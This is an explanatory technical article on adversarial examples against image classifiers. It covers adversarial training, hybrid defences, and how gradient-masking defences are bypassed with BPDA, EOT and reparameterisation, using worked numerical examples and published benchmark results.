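# Hybrid defences against adversarial examples: adversarial training combined with feature denoising, input processing and gradient obfuscation

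## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and its shortcomings

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The standard case is an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph "horse" but may label it "dog" after pixel changes that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks since 2013. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial examples made against its current weights. This gives only partial protection and requires a lot of computation, so many researchers have combined it with a second measure, such as a layer that filters noise out of the network's internal features, a transformation of the input, or a source of randomness. Some of these hybrid defences add a little robustness.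 Others only hide the gradients that attacks follow, which is called gradient masking, and an attacker who knows how the defence works can fool the network as easily as before.

### Budgets, attackers and scores

A robustness figure is meaningful only alongside the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The size of a change is measured with a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can spread the change thinly or concentrate it in a few places. The ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. The value of ε also depends on the pixel scale. Image files hold values from 0 to 255, but most papers rescale them to between 0 and 1, so "ε = 8" in one paper and "ε = 8/255" (about 0.031) in another are the same budget. For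 ℓ∞ attacks, the usual budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel colour images in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms permit different changes to an image, and a network can resist one set of changes without resisting the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change every value by that amount, which produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change a single value by 0.5, which is half the full range and about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows, so neither set of permitted changes contains the other.

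A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows and may query. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs or works on a substitute model; a transfer attack, for instance, builds adversarial examples on one network and uses them on another. In an adaptive attack, the tester designs the attack using knowledge of the particular defence under test. Measured robustness depends on the attacker's access. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially at 8/255, which classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Examples transferred from a copy without adversarial training lowered accuracy only to 86.0%, a result that on its own would have made the network look almost immune.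 Examples from a separately trained robust copy lowered it to 64.2%, and the same attack with access to the network itself lowered it to 50.0%.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the usual definitions of clean accuracy, which is measured on the original data, and robust accuracy, which is measured on adversarial examples that a stated attack has generated from those data. Robust accuracy under any real attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. For example, the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Most papers now also report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune.

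### From a linear classifier to projected gradient descent

The basic attack is easiest to derive for a linear classifier, which computes a score z = w·x + b from an input x and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. For a true label y, the prediction is correct exactly when y·z is positive. Adding a perturbation δ to x changes y·z by y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …). If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the attacker reduces y·z the most by choosing δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), which makes every term as negative as possible and lowers y·z by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

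A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2) and bias b = 0 gives the input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6) a score of 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.3, so it correctly predicts class +1. An attacker who can change each component of x by up to ε = 0.05 lowers those with positive weights and raises the others, which gives x′ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65). The score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4, to −0.1, and the prediction changes to −1. Any ε above 0.3/8 = 0.0375 would be enough.

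Real images have thousands of inputs, which makes attacks much stronger. If 3,072 weights all have size m, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 shifts the score by about 96m. Random noise of the same size per input typically shifts it by about 1.7m, because most of the contributions cancel. Good accuracy on noisy images is therefore weak evidence that a model resists attacks.

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of w and gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this gradient in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), where L is the loss and θ is the network's weights. On a linear classifier with an ordinary loss, FGSM finds exactly the perturbation derived above. On a deep network, the gradient at x reliably predicts how the loss changes only close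 to x, so one long step can miss the worst point by a wide margin.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and checks the direction after each:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull any value that now lies more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid pixel range. This is the projection.
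5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Each round computes xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection. For example, if a pixel's original value is 100 on the 0–255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, a random start might put the pixel at 103. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

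PGD can end at a local maximum that is not the point of highest loss within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attack which uses only gradients will not find examples with much higher loss than PGD does. The evidence came from networks with usable gradients, so it does not support the conjecture for defences that distort them.

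### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that increases the current network's loss most. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep this maximum loss low on average (E) over images x and labels y. If the true maximum were close to zero for every image, no adversarial examples would exist within the perturbation budget. PGD only approximates that maximum, so in practice developers get a network that resists the attacks they have tried, without proof that it resists all others.

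In each training step, the training program holds the weights fixed and runs PGD, the inner attack, on every image in a labelled batch. It computes the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, takes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights. It then runs PGD on the next batch against the new weights, so the training examples change as the network does.

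The small linear classifier can illustrate one step of adversarial training. The inner attack produces x′ with a score of −0.1, for which the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·z)), is 0.744. The gradient with respect to the weights is −0.525·x′. One update with b held at zero and a learning rate of 1 (far larger than usual, to make the changes visible) gives w = (2.24, −0.76, 3.13, −1.66). The score on the clean input rises from 0.3 to 0.76, and the score under a fresh attack on the new weights rises from −0.1 to 0.37. A small part of the gain under attack comes from the fall in the sum of the absolute weights from 8 to 7.79, which reduces how far the attack can lower the score.

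Danskin's theorem only loosely justifies adversarial training for deep networks. By the theorem, the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem when the loss is continuously differentiable. However, common network components break that condition, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

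On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran, at ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. On CIFAR-10, training with seven PGD steps gave the 45.8% already mentioned, which they called "far from satisfactory". They also found that capacity matters, because small networks that learned ordinary images well predicted one class for every input after PGD training. Networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets had no resistance to PGD.

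### What adversarial training costs and where it fails

The most obvious shortcoming of adversarial training is the amount of compute it needs. Every step of the inner attack requires its own forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that the common ten-step attack makes a training iteration take nine times as much compute as a regular one. Larger networks and more data multiply the total further. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images with 50,000 for training, used 300 million distinct synthetic images and needed more than 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOPs).

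Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Papers on robustness seldom report the same network's accuracy after ordinary training, so Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected that comparison for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. The table below includes only models for which he found a published ordinary-training accuracy for the exact same architecture. CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

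| Benchmark and budget | Models compared | Mean change in clean accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | −7.92 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | −13.96 |

Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from papers and model libraries rather than retraining the networks under one protocol, and a few of the robust models include extra defences. The CIFAR-10 figure nevertheless agrees well with a direct comparison by Mądry and colleagues, whose network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points. For some models, the true loss of accuracy is probably larger than the one in the table, because about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group were trained on extra data that ordinary baselines often lacked.

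Adversarially trained networks also overfit to the training set. They learn to withstand attacks on the images they trained on but are much less resistant to attacks on new ones. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from how much robust accuracy improves when developers add training images. The RobustBench entries below all use WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network with 70 layers and sixteen times the basic width. Robust accuracy is the lowest figure from any known evaluation at 8/255.

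| Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Extra images from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

These entries also differ in other parts of the training recipe, so the table does not isolate the effect of data. Bartoldson and colleagues held the recipe nearly constant while varying the amount and quality of synthetic images. They also found that robustness improved with more data, and that overfitting began sooner when the images were poor. More data therefore eases the problem but requires still more compute.

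Finally, protection is strongest against the kind of attack that the network met in training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes this as overfitting to specific types of attack. Even within one norm, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network dropped sharply soon after the attack budget ε passed the 0.3 used in training. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained very large ImageNet networks against ℓ∞ attacks only, then also tested them on ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. These networks beat the best earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points on ℓ2 and about 13 on ℓ1. Some protection therefore carries over to other norms, and scale increases it, but gains of that size also mean that the earlier models failed against many ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

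### Current scores and the predicted ceiling

The best CIFAR-10 result for adversarial training alone is two years old. In RobustBench's table, the largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues reaches 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first on the leaderboard. In the same table, the network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04%, and the best entry trained without additional images, real or synthetic, reaches 58.09%. Roughly half of the thirty-point gain since 2017 therefore came from better training methods and architectures on the original training set, and the other half came with extra data and the compute to use it.

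ImageNet scores depend even more on scale. *MIMIR* (2023) lists a vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters, trained by an earlier method, at 74.10% clean and 50.30% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255. Wang reported 71.0% ℓ∞-robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. This appears to be the highest published figure for adversarial training alone on ImageNet, though it comes from the developers' own evaluation. Bunzel's July 2026 catalogue of RobustBench entries does not include it, and the highest figure there is 62.12%, for a network with an add-on.

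Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether more scale would close the remaining gap in robustness. They trained WideResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted formulas for the loss. The basic form is L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and E the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Another version lets B and E depend on image quality. The fits indicated that the previous record-holding network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters then beat it by about one point using the same training compute.

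When extrapolated, the same formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ FLOPs, which the researchers equate to some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors. To find out why there would be a ceiling, they asked three people to classify the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and the three often failed too. Assuming people would classify all the remaining images correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original class unrecognisable or had produced a reasonable picture of another class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

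The agreement between the two estimates is only suggestive, because all three volunteers belonged to the research team, the networks were all from one family, and the forecast extends many orders of magnitude beyond any training run. The more durable finding is that a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 images depict, so 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target. This helps in checking claims about hybrid defences, because a defence with a reported robust accuracy well above 90% at this budget would have to correctly classify images that people misread. A weak attack is the more likely explanation for such a result.

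### Where a second measure can be added

A hybrid defence combines adversarial training with at least one other protective measure, which developers can place at several points between the raw image and the final answer. They can compress the input image, reduce its range of pixel values, resize it at random, add noise, or pass it through a generative model that redraws it without the adversarial changes, a process called purification. Inside the network, they can insert a block that filters noise from the features, the grids of intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. They can also alter the activations, which are the outputs of individual units, or the normalisation layers that rescale them. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its added activation module raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained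 ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 4.99 points on the paper's ensemble measure, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

The last place to add a defence is inference, where developers leave the trained network unchanged but alter how they obtain an answer from it, for example by averaging over several random passes or mixing its output with that of a second classifier. MixedNUTS, an entry on RobustBench, mixes a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A plain WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images reaches 93.25% and 70.69%, so the mixture gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy.

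Such comparisons depend on the attack used. MeanSparse is an operator added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its features. Its developers added it to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. A further attack, which replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

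## How gradient obfuscation works and how it is bypassed

FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If that gradient is zero, random or wrong, the attack fails, and the network scores well although it is no harder to fool. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. A tiny change to the input rarely changes which example is closest, so the output stays constant and the gradient is zero. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can often find them by attacking a smoothed version of the same classifier.

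### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Defensive distillation, once a prominent defence, shows how masking can arise in an ordinary-looking network. The developer trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities. Both compute these probabilities from their logits, the raw class scores zᵢ, with a softmax function that includes a temperature T:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

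During training, T is high, for example 100, and the network learns large logits to compensate. The developer sets T back to 1 after training. Suppose the logits of two classes differ by 500. At T = 100, the softmax gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%. At T = 1, the other class has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability, so it also becomes zero.

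Distillation lowered the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, according to *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The rate returned to almost 100% when attackers computed gradients from the logits instead of the softmax output. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) likewise reports that distillation initially lowered the rate because it removed the gradients that attacks need, without reducing the model's error.

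An attacker can also get around masking without using the defended network's gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute network on the labels that a distilled MNIST network assigned, used FGSM to generate adversarial examples on the substitute, and transferred them to the distilled network. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to the distilled network but succeeded through the substitute at every distillation temperature they tried. They attribute the difference to distillation flattening the loss near the training points, while the loss of the normally trained substitute keeps its slope.

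Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, gave the attacker access to the logits as well. They added several levels of random noise to the images they wanted to attack, recorded the defended model's logits for the noisy copies, and trained an ordinary network as a substitute to reproduce them. The noise helped the substitute learn how the logits change around each image. They then attacked the substitute step by step and checked each candidate on the defended model. This produced adversarial examples with small changes against two defences, without requiring knowledge of either. One was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones.

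*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for the special case of gradient masking in which the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable. For instance, a rounding step in front of a network has a zero gradient whatever the network's weights are. A network can also acquire misleading gradients during training, without any such component. The distinction matters to an attacker because a designed obstacle usually sits in an identifiable part of the system, which the attacker can approximate or work around.

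Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified three forms of gradient obfuscation. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices when it classifies an image. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence repeats a computation many times, feeding each result into the next round. Some defences produce more than one form.

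### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Attack software computes gradients by backpropagation. A forward pass runs the input through every layer, then a backward pass multiplies the layers' derivatives together in reverse order. If one derivative is zero, the whole product is zero. Rounding and hard thresholds have a zero derivative almost everywhere and no derivative at their jumps, so either can stop an attack that differentiates through the whole system.

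Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed, runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces the troublesome part with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The simplest version applies to a preprocessor g in front of a classifier f. A preprocessor normally has to return an image close to the original, or the classifier would make more mistakes on clean images. If g(x) ≈ x, the derivative of g is roughly that of the identity function, which is 1. At the current image x̂, the attacker can therefore use

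∇ₓ f(g(x)) |ₓ₌ₓ̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) |ₓ₌g(x̂)

The attacker processes the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, and uses that gradient to change the unprocessed image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) implements this for JPEG compression with little code. The forward function compresses and decompresses the image, and the backward function returns the incoming gradient unchanged.

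The identity approximation was used to train networks with hard thresholds before it was used in attacks. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) called it the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and credited it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The estimate is biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of threshold units, but this isn't guaranteed for several layers. The estimate is often good enough for PGD, which uses only the sign of each component and can correct some errors in later steps.

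BPDA also works on a layer inside the network. If layer fⁱ has no useful derivative, the attacker finds a differentiable function g with g(x) ≈ fⁱ(x), then uses fⁱ on the forward pass and g on the backward pass. For example, if fⁱ is a staircase function, g can be a ramp. Because the resulting gradients are slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

### A worked example with rounding

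In a simple example, a defence rounds a single input x to the nearest 0.25, giving u. A classifier then computes the score s(u) = u − 0.6 and answers A if the score is positive and B otherwise. The attacker starts at x = 0.70 and may change x by at most ε = 0.1.

The input rounds to 0.75, which gives a score of 0.15 and the answer A. Small changes to x leave the rounded value at 0.75, so the true gradient is zero and a PGD step does not move x. With the identity function on the backward pass, the gradient of the score is 1, and the attacker lowers x to reduce the score. Steps of 0.05 give the following path:

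| Input x | Rounded value | Score | Answer | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.15 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.15 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | B | 0 | 1 |

After two steps, the attacker has changed the answer without exceeding the budget. The classifier's decision boundary is still at 0.6, but the answer now changes when the raw input crosses 0.625, where rounding switches from 0.5 to 0.75. This point is slightly closer to 0.70 than 0.6 is. Rounding removed the slope the attacker could have followed to the boundary, but the attacker can still cross it within the budget.

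A second starting point shows why the forward pass has to use the real defence. At x = 0.55, the input rounds to 0.5 and the output is B. An attacker who ignores rounding on both passes would raise x to 0.61 and stop, because the bare classifier outputs A there. The defended system rounds 0.61 to 0.5 and still outputs B. With BPDA, the attacker sees this failure on the forward pass and continues to 0.63, which rounds to 0.75 and gives A. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the approximation on both passes against real defences made the attack either completely ineffective or many times weaker.

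### When the approximation is poor

The identity function is a good stand-in only if the preprocessor changes images very little. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested this on simple filters, JPEG compression and diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and use a generative model to remove it in steps. They built adversarial examples against one small diffusion purifier in front of an ordinary ResNet-50, then transferred them to other purifiers at ℓ∞ 4/255. The table shows attack success for an identity backward pass and for gradients computed through the small purifier. Both attacks average over random draws.

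| Target purifier | Identity backward pass | Gradients through the small purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 15.8% | 58.0% |

Wang and colleagues explain the gap by showing that the filters and JPEG leave a clean image almost unchanged, while diffusion purifiers alter its structure. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the identity version still succeeded 64.0% of the time against another diffusion purifier, SSNI. These were also transfer attacks, so the success rates depend partly on how closely each target resembles the purifier used to build the examples.

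A more elaborate approximation does not always help. In an experiment that took about 2,000 GPU hours, *Keep It Real* (2025) trained a U-Net, a network that maps images to images, to imitate a diffusion purifier on the backward pass. Accuracy on 100 images was 69% under attack, higher than without the attack, so the U-Net had produced no usable gradients. A second experiment ran PGD against a diffusion purifier on 64 correctly classified images and estimated worst-case accuracy at 14.1% after 100 iterations. A BPDA attack can fail because the approximation is bad, so its failure alone is weak evidence of robustness.

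Developers still put partly discrete operations into new networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, for example, uses a straight-through mechanism in its architecture and acknowledges that this obfuscates gradients. It therefore computes attack gradients from smooth surrogate models, also runs Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and reports the lowest accuracy across all attacks.

### Stochastic gradients and EOT

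A randomised defence changes its computation at random each time it classifies an image, for example by resizing the input to a random size or switching off randomly chosen activations (activation pruning). The gradient from one run is correct for that run's random changes, but these will be different when the defence classifies the finished adversarial example. An attack that uses a single run per step therefore follows a noisy gradient.

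Expectation over Transformation (EOT) replaces this single gradient with an average. The attacker knows the distribution T from which the defence draws a transformation t, but not which one it will draw next. The aim is to raise the expected loss, whose gradient is

∇ₓ E₍t∼T₎[L(t(x))] = E₍t∼T₎[∇ₓ L(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x))

where L(t(x)) is the loss on the transformed image and t₁ to tₖ are random draws. At each step, the attacker makes k new draws, computes a gradient for each, averages them and updates the image. Making new draws every time matters, because an attack on a small fixed set of transformations can overfit to that set and fail on others.

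Suppose a defence chooses between two transformations with equal probability. For one pixel, the gradient of the loss is +3 under one transformation and −1 under the other. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, so with a single draw it is equally likely to move the pixel up or down and makes no progress on average. With ten draws, the average is positive whenever at least three draws give +3, which happens in about 95% of steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that ten draws gave useful gradients against activation pruning.

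EOT came from work on physical objects. Ordinary adversarial images often stop working when a camera photographs them from a new angle or in different light. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) optimised each image to stay adversarial across a range of such changes. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, then tested each result under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, brightness, noise and shifts. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9%. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial surface pattern, which the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in only two. A defence that transforms images at random poses much the same problem, except that the attacker can simulate the transformations exactly.

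EOT needs more computation as the number of draws grows. An attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step needs 1,000 forward and backward passes for each image. If a random transformation is also non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA to obtain a gradient for each draw and EOT to average the gradients.

### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterisation

Some defences run an optimisation loop or a generative model over each image before classifying it. To differentiate through the loop, the attacker has to treat its rounds as layers of one very deep network, and the gradient can become too small or too large to be useful. Over 100 rounds, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size if each round multiplies it by 0.9, and grows almost 14,000-fold if each round multiplies it by 1.1.

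Reparameterisation removes the loop from the attacker's calculation. Let g be a loop that moves any input onto a particular set of images, such as those that a generative model can produce. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs always lie in that set and which g therefore leaves unchanged:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z

Writing the adversarial image as x = h(z) gives f(g(x)) = f(h(z)), and g drops out. The attacker can now search over z, for example by solving

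min over z of ‖h(z) − x₀‖² + c·ℓ(f(h(z)))

where x₀ is the original image, ℓ is a term that is small when the classifier is wrong, and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful attack.

For example, suppose g uses many small steps to move any point in the plane to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1, and the classifier outputs A if the first coordinate is above 0.6 and B otherwise. The attacker sets h(z) = (cos z, sin z), which always lies on the circle, so g leaves it unchanged and the attacker does not need to differentiate through g. At z = 50°, the first coordinate is 0.643 and the output is A. The derivative of cos z is −sin z, which is negative here, so the attacker increases the angle to lower the first coordinate. At 54°, it is 0.588 and the output is B, although the point has moved by only 0.07.

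The method only works if g leaves these points unchanged. Defense-GAN, which uses a generative model to redraw images, met this condition only in theory. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, but the defence's imperfect search turned them into different images, and the attack failed. They switched to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, another generative defence with a long computation, so the three methods do not match the three kinds of obfuscation one to one.

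Diffusion purifiers have revived the problem of long computations. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against them to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Memory use is high because backpropagation normally stores intermediate results from every round. *ADBM* (2024) traces how this affected tests of DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier. DiffPure's developers approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which later researchers found to be flawed. One group then used a surrogate for the purification process, but this did not give the full gradient. Another group obtained the full gradient through gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed. This takes more computing time, and the group ran too few attack steps or EOT samples. Such a purifier may therefore score high only because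 the testers lacked the memory or time for a thorough attack.

### The ICLR 2018 case study

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried their methods on nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. They chose papers that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof, excluding two with provable guarantees and one that made only black-box claims. One of the nine proposed local intrinsic dimensionality as a measure for detecting adversarial examples, not as a defence. The table groups the papers by the form of obfuscation found.

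| Gradient problem | Methods examined | How the attackers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Thermometer encoding; input transformations; local intrinsic dimensionality | BPDA, with EOT for random transformations; high-confidence adversarial examples against the detector |
| Stochastic | Activation pruning; random resizing and padding | EOT |
| Vanishing or exploding | PixelDefend; Defense-GAN | BPDA; reparameterisation for an idealised Defense-GAN |
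| None found | PGD adversarial training; cascade adversarial training | Ordinary iterative attacks |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the original papers' threat models, the new attacks bypassed six of them completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and bypassed Defense-GAN partially, reducing accuracy to 55%. Four of the seven papers had also proposed combining their method with adversarial training, but these figures are for the methods without it.

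The results differed sharply for adversarial training. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Cascade adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on an earlier network, kept only 15% at ε = 0.015, where PGD adversarial training kept over 70%. However, the developers of the cascade method had already run a strong attack and claimed little more than 15%.

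Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave two reasons for believing that PGD adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients. First, gradient-based attacks on the network succeeded on some images, but not often enough to contradict the published claims. Second, the original evaluation had included every check that they recommended for spotting obfuscation. For example, Mądry and colleagues had found that multi-step attacks beat one-step attacks, and that attacks with full access to the network were stronger than transferred ones.

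The design of PGD adversarial training also suggests that it doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients, because it changes the weights and adds no rounding, randomness or long loop between the input and the answer. Later tests have changed the result very little. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients, is 44.04%, only three points below the 2018 figure. This evidence doesn't prove that stronger attacks would fail.

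The judgement also applies only to training with a strong inner attack. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it at ε = 0.3. Examples computed on the network itself fooled it 10.12% of the time and examples computed on a substitute 38.54%, a clear case of masking. When they trained at ε = 0.3, the rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that training against larger changes prevented the black-box attack. But they had tested the network only with the one-step method they used in training, so they could not have seen the weakness to PGD that Mądry and colleagues later found in such networks.

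## What adversarial training learns when its attack is weak

Adversarial training can teach a network to resist only the examples that its inner attack produces. If that attack is weak, because it takes a single step or because part of the network disturbs the attack's gradients, the training loss can fall without the network becoming any harder to fool. This is the main risk in a hybrid defence, since many measures that developers add to adversarial training also disturb gradients.

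### Two ways to lower the training loss

Let W(θ) be the average loss of a network with weights θ at the worst perturbation within the budget, and let A(θ) be its average loss at the perturbation that the inner attack actually finds. The gap G(θ) = W(θ) − A(θ) is never negative. Training works on the loss it can measure, which is

A(θ) = W(θ) − G(θ)

This loss falls if W(θ) falls, which is what the developer wants. It also falls if G(θ) grows, meaning the attack has become worse at finding perturbations that still exist. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) described both outcomes for training with one-step attacks such as FGSM. They argued that if a network is flexible enough, the training problem has at least two very different global minima. At one, no permitted perturbation causes a high loss. At the other, which they called degenerate, the loss on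 FGSM examples is far below the true maximum because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss around it.

A small change to the loss curve can make FGSM fail, as an example with one pixel shows. Suppose an attacker can change the pixel's value by up to 1 in either direction, and the loss rises steadily from 0.1 at −1 to 3.0 at +1. The slope at the original value is positive, so FGSM moves to +1, where the loss is highest. Now suppose the weights change so that a narrow kink at the original value reverses the slope there, while the rest of the curve stays the same. FGSM then moves to −1, where the loss is 0.1. The training loss has fallen by 2.9, but the worst-case loss is still 3.0, and an attack that started slightly to one side of the kink would find it.

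Training can produce such a kink without directly optimising for it. The training program treats the altered image as fixed when it computes the gradient for the weights, so it does not calculate how the update will affect the next attack. But once the weights reach a region where the attack fails, the altered images are easy to classify, so the loss is low and nothing in it pushes the weights back.

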